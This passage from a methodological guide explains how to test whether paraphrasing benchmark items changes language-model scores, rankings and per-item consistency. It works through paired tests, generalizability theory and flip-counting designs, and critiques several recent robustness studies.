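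7. Have people mark a random sample of replies from each version without seeing the grader's verdicts, and compare the grader's error rates between versions. Detecting a difference between 95% and 90% acceptance takes more than 400 correct replies per version. With less time, read the replies to items whose marks differ between versions. This will catch false drops, but not real ones that a lenient judge has hidden.
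8. If the grader needs repair, grade all the saved replies again, not just those from the version with the lower score.
9. Where a judge gave the marks, grade a sample again with the same instructions and once more with reworded ones. If the gap between versions depends on the judge's instructions, report the range.
10. Compare the two sets of runs of the original with each other first. Then compare the original with each new version, item by item, using a test for paired results.

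## Measuring the change in scores and rankings

Grading the replies produces a table of marks, with one row per item and one column per version. A tester can use this table to calculate how far a model's score moves when the wording changes, and whether that change would alter a comparison between models.

### Comparing two versions

If a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right in the original wording and 760 right in a paraphrase, its score falls by 4.0 points. Counting the items it got right in both versions, only in the original, only in the paraphrase, and in neither shows where the drop comes from.

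| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 710 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 150 |

The 860 items with the same mark in both versions cancel out. The drop comes entirely from the other 140. If the paraphrase made no difference on average, each of these would have been equally likely to change in either direction, so about 70 would have gone each way. *McNemar's test* measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b items going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

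(b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 140 = 11.4

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more less than 0.1% of the time. If fewer than about 25 marks change, an exact binomial test is more reliable.

The test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, but not how large the drop might be. For that the tester needs a confidence interval:

1. For each item, subtract the original's mark from the paraphrase's mark. The result is −1, 0 or 1.
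2. Average these differences over all n items. Here the average is −0.040, or −4.0 points.
3. Calculate the standard error of the average, which is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here it is √138.4 / 1,000, or about 1.2 points.
4. Multiply by 1.96 to get the 95% interval, which is ±2.3 points. The drop is probably between 1.7 and 6.3 points.

A tester who wrongly treats 80% and 76% as results from two separate sets of items will get an interval of ±3.6 points, more than 50% wider than the paired interval. Pairing narrows the interval because most hard items are hard in both versions, and subtracting one mark from the other removes that shared difficulty. It helps less when the two versions' marks agree less. If the marks were unrelated, about 344 items would have different marks on the two versions instead of 140, and the paired interval would also be ±3.6 points. Miller recommends question-level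 differences for comparing two models, and the same arithmetic works for comparing one model's results on two versions.

If the tester ran each version several times, its score is the share of correct runs instead of 0 or 1. Step 3 then uses the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, and McNemar's test no longer applies.

A non-significant result is weak evidence that wording has no effect, because the test may have been too small to detect one. *Equivalence tests* address this problem, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses them in a related setting. The tester decides in advance how large a change would matter, say two points, and concludes that the score is stable only if the confidence interval for the change lies entirely within that margin. This takes many items, about 5,400 for an interval of ±1 point if 14% of marks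 change.

*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models misuse stored memories about a user, compared failure rates on 50 original samples and their paraphrases. In one test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68% to 76%. In another, GPT-5.2 stayed at 52%. The paper concludes that wording hardly matters, but these results only make very large effects unlikely and leave moderate ones possible. Each sample is worth two points, so even a ten-point rise could come from just five samples, too few to reach the 5% threshold in an exact test.

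### More than two versions

*Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test to three or more versions. Let k be the number of versions, C the number of items answered correctly in a given version, R the number of versions in which a given item is answered correctly, and T the total number of correct answers. Then

Q = (k − 1)(k ΣC² − T²) / (kT − ΣR²)

The first sum runs over versions and the second over items. Suppose the model above also gets 770 items right in a third version, answering 680 items correctly in all three versions, 110 in two, 70 in one and 140 in none. Then Q = 2 × 2,600 / 360 = 14.4. With three versions the 5% threshold is 5.99, so the versions differ by more than chance would explain. McNemar's test on each pair, with a correction for multiple comparisons, can then show which versions differ. With only the first two versions, Q equals the 11.4 calculated earlier.

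Q is meaningful only if each column represents the same change for every item. Columns meet this condition when each one is an instruction placed before all the questions, as in the work of Mizrahi and colleagues, or a formal rewrite applied to every item. Free paraphrases do not meet it, because the third paraphrase of one item has no particular connection to the third paraphrase of another. Reordering the paraphrases within an item would therefore change Q without changing the data. For free paraphrases, the tester should average the marks within each item and compare that average with the mark on the original.

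Marks on different versions of the same item are also not independent. Five paraphrases of each of 200 items produce 1,000 marks, but a model that can't solve an item will probably fail most of its paraphrases. If each item has k versions and the marks on any two of them have correlation ρ, the standard error of the average is √(1 + (k − 1)ρ) times what it would be if all the marks were independent. For a model scoring 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points if the 1,000 marks are treated as independent, but 2.6 points if ρ = 0.8. *evalci* cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for such clustering are more than three times those that ignore it.

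The easiest correction is a bootstrap that resamples whole items. A program draws 200 items at random with replacement, keeps every version and run of each, and recalculates the result. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions for this reason, as do Thakur and colleagues.

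Sometimes the independent unit is larger than an item. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 285 prompts from 34 basic scenarios, partly by swapping one animal for another, and clustered their standard errors by scenario. For reading tests with many questions about one passage, standard errors need to be clustered by passage.

### Mean, spread and worst case

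A report on several versions should give the original score, the mean across versions and a measure of spread. For versions that apply to every item, the standard deviation of the version scores is a better measure than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which tends to widen as the tester adds versions. The standard deviation still includes some noise, because scores on a finite set of items would differ slightly even between versions that are equally hard for the model.

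"Worst case" can mean either the model's score on its worst single version, as in the losses Romanou and colleagues report, or the share of items the model answers correctly in every version. The second figure is usually much lower. Thakur and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. On average, the share of problems solved in every version was 74.7 percentage points below the share solved in at least one. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions, but solved 38.2% of them in every version and 99.2% in at least one.

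The 38.2% depends heavily on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 20 versions would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) measured this dependence for Llama-2-70B-chat by averaging over all sets of a given number of paraphrases.

| Paraphrases per question | Worst score | Best score |
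|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 54.1 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The paper uses ten paraphrases because the figures level off at about that number, although an eleventh still lowers the worst score by half a point. The worst scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of versions and, ideally, the same method of writing them.

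The number of versions of each item to run depends on which figure the tester wants. A few are enough to estimate the mean score. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in most open-weight models' scores to differences between versions of the same item. At that share, a model scoring 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points with one version per item, 1.4 with five and 1.3 with ten. Unlimited versions would only reduce it to just under 1.3, because the remaining error comes from the choice of items. Their versions included typing errors as well as paraphrases, so the gain from adding paraphrases alone may be smaller.

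*How many prompts, models, and runs* (Kishore, 2026) recommends six to ten checked paraphrases for measuring the spread across wordings. In the tutorial's simulated example, four wordings gave an estimated variance of 0.053 with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996, which barely limits how large the variance could be. No number of paraphrases is enough to establish the worst case, so the tester should choose a number in advance and publish it.

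Running 100 templates on a 1,000-item benchmark requires 100,000 answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread from a small part of the table. The tester runs a sample of template–item pairs and fits a statistical model that predicts each mark from the template and the item. In the model's simplest form, each template raises or lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item. The fitted model fills in the missing marks, and averaging the marks for each template gives its estimated score.

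PromptEval could estimate the median template score accurately from 200 evaluations, in most cases with less than a hundredth of the usual computing. Extreme scores needed more evaluations, so the method is least helpful for finding the worst template. It also relies on templates that many items share. A free paraphrase applies to only one item, so results on other items provide much less information about its effect.

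### Which differences reorder models

Scores may fall on a new version of a benchmark without changing any comparison between models. If a rewording lowers every model's score by eight points, the published scores are too high for that wording, but the ranking is still correct. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, separates such shared shifts from shifts that change the ranking.

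The theory treats each mark as a sum of effects and estimates how much each one varies. Kishore's tutorial applies it to language models that grade students' writing, so the object being measured is the student's text. Here the object is the tested model, as in Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), and the conditions that vary are items and versions. The values in the table are invented and are given in squared percentage points.

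| Component | Meaning | Effect on scores | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better overall | The difference to be measured | 25 |
| Item | Some items are easier for all models | Moves all together | 800 |
| Version | Some versions are easier for all models | Moves all together | 4 |
| Item × version | A version makes certain items easier for all models | Moves all together | 100 |
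| Model × item | Models are good at different items | Reorders | 300 |
| Model × version | A version costs some models more than others | Reorders | 1 |
| Remainder | Three-way effects and variation between runs | Reorders | 350 |

The tester can estimate these values with a mixed-effects regression that has a random effect for each row, provided all models answer the same versions of the same items. Averaging over items and versions then shrinks each component by the number of things averaged. With σ² for a variance, m for model, i for item, v for version, and n for the number of items or versions, the *relative* error variance contains only the components that reorder models:

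σ²(relative) = σ²(mi)/n(i) + σ²(mv)/n(v) + σ²(remainder)/(n(i) × n(v))

The *absolute* error variance adds the components that move all scores together:

σ²(absolute) = σ²(relative) + σ²(i)/n(i) + σ²(v)/n(v) + σ²(iv)/(n(i) × n(v))

Relative error matters for a leaderboard, while absolute error matters when the score itself is needed, such as to check whether a model exceeds a required 80%. In both formulas, the terms for version and for model × version don't shrink when the tester adds items. The next table applies the formulas to the invented values. Its last column gives the smallest difference that distinguishes two models at the 95% level, using Anand's formula, 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance).

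| Design | Answers per model | Relative error | Absolute error | Distinguishable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 version | 500 | 1.5 points | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 items, 1 version | 5,000 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 500 items, 5 versions | 2,500 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |

Adding four versions improves every figure more than adding 4,500 items, at half the cost. The calculation changes with free paraphrases because no version is common to all items. The effects of individual paraphrases then average out over items, but an effect that a rewriter introduces into all its paraphrases does not, and the tester can detect it only by using several rewriters.

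Researchers often summarise such results as a *generalizability coefficient*, the model variance divided by the sum of the model variance and the relative error variance. Using the absolute error variance instead gives the *dependability coefficient*. For 500 items and one version, the coefficients are 0.92 (25/27.3) and 0.76 (25/33.1), respectively, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

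Using only one version also caps the first coefficient, because adding items never removes the model × version term. Here the cap is 25/26, or 0.96, which is high enough not to matter. Anand found a much lower cap on MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers. The coefficient for a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions were used, or 0.80 when the analysis included only current judges.

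These coefficients also depend on which models the tester includes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and changed only how much the graded answers differed in quality. As a result, a related reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. For the same reason, a benchmark that compares tiny models with frontier models will have a high coefficient even if it can't separate the top three. In the design with 500 items and five versions, the coefficient is 0.96, but it falls to 0.52 for a group of similar models whose variance is 1 instead of 25. The error in points is the same for both groups, so testers should report it next to any coefficient.

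In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a benchmark with an answer key, using four wordings of the instructions. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score, item × model effects for 10.5%, and all the effects of the instructions combined for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. For this benchmark, Messing recommends using all the available items first, then spending the remaining budget on more wordings instead of repeated runs.

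Messing excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the instructions' share from 2.7% to 70%. A variance analysis can't separate a grading failure from a real effect of wording, so grading has to be checked first.

Messing's 2.7% and the finding by Romanou and colleagues that about half of the variance comes from changes to the prompt can both be true. Romanou and colleagues analysed single marks, while Messing analysed an average over hundreds of items. Many individual marks can change while the average hardly moves, because gains and losses cancel. The two studies also changed different things, and neither figure measures the effect of paraphrasing the questions alone.

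### Scores fall more than rankings change

The largest paraphrase study by number of models is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, from September 2025. Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the original and its five paraphrases. Six of the models had nearly identical scores of about 24%, which suggests that they picked the same option every time. Their answers would then never change, so the average probably understates how much the other models' answers varied.

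The researchers built 1,000 random copies of each benchmark, choosing either the original or one of its paraphrases for every question. On MMLU, 28 models had an original score above the middle half of their scores on the copies, five had one within that range and one had one below it. The range is a weak criterion because half of the models would fall outside it by chance. It is also very narrow on a benchmark as large as MMLU, so even a small drop counts. But chance alone would not produce a split of 28 above and one below. Average accuracy was about 59% on the originals and 54% on the paraphrases, though these averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

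Rankings changed much less. *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and a τ of 0.9 means about 28 of those pairs swapped order. Since the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, most pairs were too far apart to swap.

Lunardi and colleagues also defend their paraphrases by noting that the number of distinct answers per question rose as they included more paraphrases. They take this as a sign that the paraphrases add variety while preserving the meaning. But the number can't fall as paraphrases are added, and it would also rise if some of them changed the question's meaning, so the increase doesn't validate the paraphrases.

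In February 2026, Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models with the synonym and grammar changes described earlier. The table gives the average loss in score for each benchmark and the τ between the original and new rankings. AMEGA is a set of 135 open-ended clinical questions.

| Benchmark | Loss, synonyms | Loss, grammar | τ, synonyms | τ, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
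| SQuAD (word overlap with the answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores the most but barely changed the rankings. Only two or three of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. Models that originally scored above 75% all lost similar amounts, between 8.3 and 9.7 points, so this is mostly what generalizability theory calls a version effect. The altered Maslow item is one possible cause of the loss.

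Rankings moved more on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th with grammatical changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are fragile. A simpler explanation is that SQuAD had only 1,000 questions, while MMLU had 15,858. Changes that affect one model on one item average out more over a large benchmark than a small one. Recalculating τ for random samples of 1,000 MMLU questions would show how much of the difference benchmark size explains.

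The number of questions also affects which drops are significant. McNemar's test gave strong evidence that Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.9 points on MMLU, but Qwen3-235B's larger loss of 2.1 points on SQuAD was not significant even at the 5% level. The number of significant results is therefore a poor guide to which benchmark is more sensitive.

Other 2026 results are mixed. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on checked paraphrases. All 13 lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K when their scores were averaged across versions, but five gained on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points on average but only 0.4 when the researchers used its most common answer across the versions of each question. Its losses therefore came mainly from isolated wordings of questions it could usually solve. Those wordings could be faulty paraphrases, or the model could have a real weakness with them.

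Only one of the models that Romanou and colleagues tested, GPT-5, lost more than 1.2 points on average under paraphrase, even though they took the worst of three kinds of paraphrase, which should exaggerate any loss. The newest models in any of these studies are about a year old, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases across all the changes they tested. Swapping two adjacent models is enough to count as a changed ranking, and such swaps can be trivial. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, for example, GPT-4.1-mini led GPT-4.1 by 0.9 points on the original GSM8K questions and trailed it by 0.1 across versions. But adding quotation marks or line breaks around a prompt with no worked examples did more than reverse near-ties, reducing the average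 rank correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67.

The change in the gap between two models' scores is more informative than a rank correlation when choosing between them. For each item, the tester subtracts model B's mark from model A's in each version, then subtracts the original version's result from the changed version's. The average over all items is the change in the gap, and resampling the items gives a confidence interval for it. Suppose that on 1,000 items model A falls from 84% to 80% and model B from 82% to 81%. The order reverses and the gap changes by 3 points. If 140 of A's marks and 120 of B's changed, independently of each other, the interval is about ±3.2 points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

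## Counting answers that change on the same question

An average can stay the same while many individual results change, because gains and losses cancel. GPT-4o, for example, got 79.2% of a sample of MATH-500 problems right in the original wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports the same score when each problem is marked by the model's most common result across its wordings. But the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems, so GPT-4o must have gone from right to wrong on about 5% of the sample and from wrong to right on about another 5%.

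Some published counts of changed results include changes other than flips. On SimpleQA, the same researchers marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B's result on the original differed from its most common result on 21.8% of the questions. But only 1.1% of its results on the originals and 0.6% of its most common results were correct, so at most 1.7% of the questions can have changed between correct and not correct. In nearly all the other cases, the model gave a wrong answer in one condition and no answer in the other.

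### Measures for individual items

The table shows invented results for five items, each with an original and five rewordings.

| Item | Original | Rewordings right, out of 5 | Share of all versions right, p | Spread, √(p(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | Right | 4 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| C | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| D | Wrong | 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| E | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

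*Agreement across versions* is the share of items with the same result in every version, which is 40% here (A and E). Item E counts even though the model always gets it wrong. A tester can also compare the answers themselves, as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* does. This requires no answer key. Item E then shows disagreement if the model chooses different wrong options in different versions.

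The *semantic consistency rate* is the share of items that a model gets right in every version. Only item A qualifies, so the rate is 20%, although the model got 60% of the originals right.

The *per-item spread*, √(p(1−p)), is the standard deviation of an item's marks across its versions. It is 0 when all the marks match and peaks at 0.5 when half the answers are right. It doesn't distinguish mostly right items from mostly wrong ones, since an item answered correctly in one version of six has the same spread as item B.

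The *conditional inconsistency rate* is the share of items answered correctly in the original wording that the model gets wrong in at least one rewording. The model got items A, B and C right in the original wording but failed a rewording of B and C, so the rate is 67%. Item D's result also depends on the wording, but it doesn't count because the model got the original wrong.

Thomas and Thomas found a correlation of −0.97 between average spread and accuracy across nine models, and call it algebraically inevitable because p determines both. This is true for a single item, but not for averages over many items. For example, a model that gets half the items right in every version and the other half wrong in every version has 50% accuracy and no spread. On a set of harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the correlation was only −0.42 and not statistically significant. The −0.97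 correlation probably arises because models that are nearly always right have few wrong answers, which leaves little room for spread.

### How small differences in accuracy compound

Suppose a model has the same chance, a, of answering any version of any item correctly, and the results are independent. Its chance of getting all k versions of an item right is then a^k. The table compares two such models.

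| Versions per item | All right, 96% accuracy | All right, 86% accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 10 points |
| 3 | 88% | 64% | 25 points |
| 6 | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| 10 | 66% | 22% | 44 points |

With six versions of each question, two models that differ by 10 points in accuracy differ by 38 points in consistency, even though no wording is harder than any other for either model.

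Accuracy also limits how many items can flip. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show this for multiple-choice questions with reordered options, and the same reasoning applies to rewording. If an item flips, the model must have answered at least one version of it wrong, so with k versions of each item and average accuracy a, the share of items that flip can't exceed k(1−a). With six versions, the limit is 84% for a model with 86% accuracy but only 6% for one with 99%, so a benchmark that models have nearly solved can't show many flips.

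Real results are not independent in this way, because some items are harder than others. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the items right and has a 60% chance of answering each version of the other 10% correctly. Its accuracy is again 96%, but it gets all six versions right on about 90% of the items instead of 78%. In general, the average of p^k over items is at least (average p)^k.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates chance variation within a task from differences between tasks. In its example, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, an average of 35%. The agent's chance of succeeding on both of two attempts at the same randomly chosen task is 19%. Squaring the average gives only 12% because it ignores the differences between tasks.

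### FormInv's consistency rates

FormInv, Thomas and Thomas's collection of reworded theorems, shows this compounding in real results. Nine models read a total of 366 versions of 50 true theorems, including the originals, and judged whether each version was true.

| Model | Accuracy | Right in every version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% |
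| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% |

To find out how much of the 32-point range in consistency was due to accuracy, Thomas and Thomas randomly shuffled each model's marks across all the versions 10,000 times, recalculating its consistency rate each time. Shuffling keeps the model's accuracy the same but removes any connection between versions of the same theorem. The shuffled marks produced a range of 40 points, so differences in accuracy alone could account for the observed range.

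The models' actual consistency rates were about nine points higher on average than the shuffled ones, and the difference was significant for six of the eight models in this test. Thomas and Thomas conclude that failures cluster, meaning that a model that fails one version of a theorem is more likely to fail another. This is correct, but failures would also cluster if some theorems were simply harder than others. In the invented example with 90% easy items, consistency is 12 points above the independent prediction, and none of that gap is due to wording.

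Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) interpret the same kind of excess more favourably in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They ran nine models in 24 configurations that varied the wording, prompt examples, temperature and added noise. On IMDB film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 81% to 94% of reviews. If errors were independent across configurations, that share would be only 33% to 54%, and the researchers take the difference as evidence of robustness beyond chance. But a set with many clear reviews and a few ambiguous ones would produce the same pattern, so an excess over independence is weak evidence of either robustness or a special weakness.

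Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and suggested that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness separately. However, their results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, include a counterexample. The accuracies of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on 56%.

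Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy across wordings differed by no more than two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was more likely to be right in all five wordings, while the other was more likely to be right in at least one. This is partly arithmetic, because with two wordings, the chance of being right in both plus the chance of being right in at least one equals twice the average accuracy, so if two models have equal averages, the one that leads on the first measure must trail on the second. Both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs, but some of those gaps were large. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, yet the older model was 10.0 points ahead on getting all five right and 9.3 points behind on getting at least one right. The older model therefore suits a user who needs the same correct answer every time, and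 the newer one suits a user who can check answers and retry.

### Does a correct original remove difficulty?

Thomas and Thomas use the conditional inconsistency rate to compare models without the effect of accuracy. They removed the paraphrases that their audit had flagged as faulty, then took the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 failed at least one rewording of 2 of these theorems (4.7%), and Claude Haiku failed at least one rewording of 18 (41.9%). Thomas and Thomas describe this 37-point gap as controlled for difficulty.

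In Thomas and Thomas's larger set of 103 theorems, every model got 84 right in the original wording. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3 failed a rewording of 9.5% of those 84, and Claude Haiku failed a rewording of 41.7%. Thomas and Thomas call the larger set independent, but it includes the first 50 theorems. Haiku's rate barely changed from the first set, while the ratio between the two models' rates fell from about nine to about four. The higher ratio depended on only two theorems that DeepSeek failed when they were reworded.

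Using the same theorems for all models is an improvement, because no model's rate is made worse by theorems that only it finds hard in the original wording. But one correct answer doesn't show that a theorem is easy for a model. A model with a 90% chance of answering each version correctly has a 47% chance of failing at least one of six rewordings (1 − 0.9⁶). For a model with a 99% chance, the figure is 6%. Their conditional inconsistency rates would differ by 41 points even if rewording made nothing harder for either model. Thomas and Thomas report accuracies of 87% to 97% on the 43 theorems. With six independent rewordings, those accuracies alone would produce rates of 57% and 17%, a gap of 40 points.

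Counting only the items that the model got right in the original wording also selects lucky successes. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each version correctly for 80% of the items, and a 50% chance for the other 20%. Its accuracy is 86% on both the originals and the rewordings. Half of the harder items pass in the original wording, and nearly all of those fail at least one of six rewordings. The conditional inconsistency rate, which is the share of items passed in the original wording that fail at least one rewording, is 35%, although the original wording has no advantage over the others. In the other direction, 99% of the items that the model got wrong in the original wording are right in at least one rewording. Reporting only the 35% would make rewording look harmful when it has no effect on average accuracy.

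Faghih and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a success repeats in a new wording. If μ is the average of p over all items and Var(p) is its variance between items, the chance is

μ + Var(p)/μ

In the example above, selecting items with a correct original raises the expected accuracy on the next wording from 86% to 0.86 + 0.0324/0.86, or about 90%. If this selection removed difficulty altogether, the expected accuracy would be 100%.

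Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can get lucky in this way. It may pass the original question only because the benchmark happens to use a wording that suits it.

Changes from wrong to right are common. On GSM8K, the median model in the study by Faghih and colleagues failed at least one rewording of 18% of the items it had originally got right, and got at least one rewording right for 64% of the items it had originally got wrong. For a model with 93.8% accuracy on the 902 original items, these percentages amount to about 152 items with a new failure and 36 with a new success, because the model had far fewer wrong answers to begin with. On TruthfulQA, the median percentages were closer, at 65% for new failures and 56% for new successes.

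The conditional inconsistency rate had a correlation of −0.57 with accuracy on the original questions. Thomas and Thomas call the rate "largely orthogonal to accuracy" in their conference abstract, but they acknowledge in the full paper that it still tracks capability.

Claude Haiku's high rate also depends partly on every theorem being true. Thomas and Thomas created a false version of each theorem by making a small change, such as dropping a condition, and reworded these too.

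| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every version, true statements | 74% | 50% |
| Right in every version, false statements | 86% | 82% |
| Conditional inconsistency rate, true statements | 12.8% | 39.6% |
| Conditional inconsistency rate, false statements | 6.7% | 14.6% |

They conclude that rewording more often makes a model reject a theorem than accept a false statement. However, a tendency to answer "false" whenever a statement looks unfamiliar would produce the same pattern. The comparison also mixes two rewriters, since GPT-4o reworded the true statements and Claude the false ones.

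### What repeated sampling adds

Thomas and Thomas ran each version eight times at a temperature of 0.7 to check whether the failures were due to random variation between runs. They counted a failure as systematic if at most a quarter of the eight answers were correct, and as stochastic if the share was between a quarter and three quarters. Of the 48 theorems Claude Haiku knew in the original wording, 18 (37.5%) had at least one failure of either kind, and 17 (35.4%) had at least one systematic failure. For Claude Sonnet, the numbers were 6 and 5 out of 47.

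The rule can misclassify theorems, because one bad version out of several is enough to count a theorem as systematic. If every answer were a coin toss, a theorem with six rewordings would have a 61% chance of counting as systematic and about a 39% chance of counting as stochastic. Only 1 of Haiku's 18 counted as stochastic, so chance is not the main explanation for Haiku's failures.

DeepSeek V3 had the lowest rate, at 4.0%, and most of the other models were between 8% and 18%. Thomas and Thomas rightly decline to rank the models in this middle group, because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. Haiku's interval, 23% to 50%, overlaps with DeepSeek R1's, 8% to 31%, although Thomas and Thomas say it is separate from every other model's. R1's figure comes from a single run, because its temperature can't be set.

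Faghih and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Four models answered each of seven wordings of every item five times, and the researchers calculated how often two of a model's answers to an item differed in correctness, with the same wording and with different wordings. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rate was 6.6% with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. The rate was significantly higher with different wordings in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

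The difference between these figures is the average squared difference between the chances of a correct answer on two wordings of an item, so it is zero if wording has no effect. Let p₁ and p₂ be those chances. Two answers to different wordings disagree with probability p₁(1−p₂) + p₂(1−p₁). Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂), averaged over the two wordings. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p₁−p₂)². For Qwen-3 8B, the average is 0.106, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points between wordings of the same item.

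Repeated sampling can show that one text reliably gets a different result from another. It can't show why, since a rewording that fails in all eight runs may be faulty or may be harder. It also doesn't correct for an original wording that happened to favour the model, because that wording will succeed in all eight runs. Formal models of difficulty, which use results from many LLMs, address part of this problem.

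### A design for counting flips

Every item should have the same number of versions, since each extra version is another chance to fail. In FormInv, some theorems have more paraphrases than others.

If items already have different numbers of versions, the tester can choose a common number k and calculate, for each item, the share of possible sets of k versions in which the model answers every version correctly. For an item answered correctly in c of its m versions, Faghih and colleagues give this share as C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. When k is 6, an item answered correctly in seven of eight versions scores 7/28, or 0.25. An item with fewer than k versions can't be included.

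Repeats of the original question need as many chances to produce a changed answer as the rewordings get. Ok and colleagues show this with three recent OpenAI models on MMLU. They put the answer options in four orders and ran the first order a second time.

| Model | Answer changes somewhere in four orders | Two runs of the same order differ | Two different orders differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
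| GPT-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

When both comparisons use two answers, only GPT-6-luna shows a clear effect of order. Comparing the first column with the second would suggest a large effect on all three models, but the first column has four chances to find a change and the second has only two.

The same design works for rewording. The tester runs the original once as a reference, then runs it six more times and runs each of six rewordings once. The following invented results are for 500 items.

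| | Originally right (420), then wrong at least once in six | Originally wrong (80), then right at least once in six |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the original | 25 (6%) | 14 (18%) |
| Rewordings | 105 (25%) | 44 (55%) |

Repeating the original accounts for 6 of the 25 percentage points in the first column. The other 19 are evidence that this model's answers depend on the wording, but not that the rewordings are worse for it than the original. To test that, the tester can use a rewording as the reference and count failures among five other rewordings, then do the same with the original as the reference. If the failure rate is clearly higher with the original as the reference, the original wording probably gives the model an advantage, perhaps through memorisation. The tester should report the average score on each version next to these counts.

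The number of items limits how precisely a tester can compare models. Thomas and Thomas calculate that a consistency rate of 75% has a margin of about 12 points with 50 items, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200. Estimates for single items are much less certain. They calculate that seven versions can leave an item's true share of correct answers uncertain by as much as 0.51 in either direction, and that guaranteeing a margin of 0.2 takes at least 46 versions. A list of "fragile" items based on a handful of versions is therefore provisional until those items are tested further.

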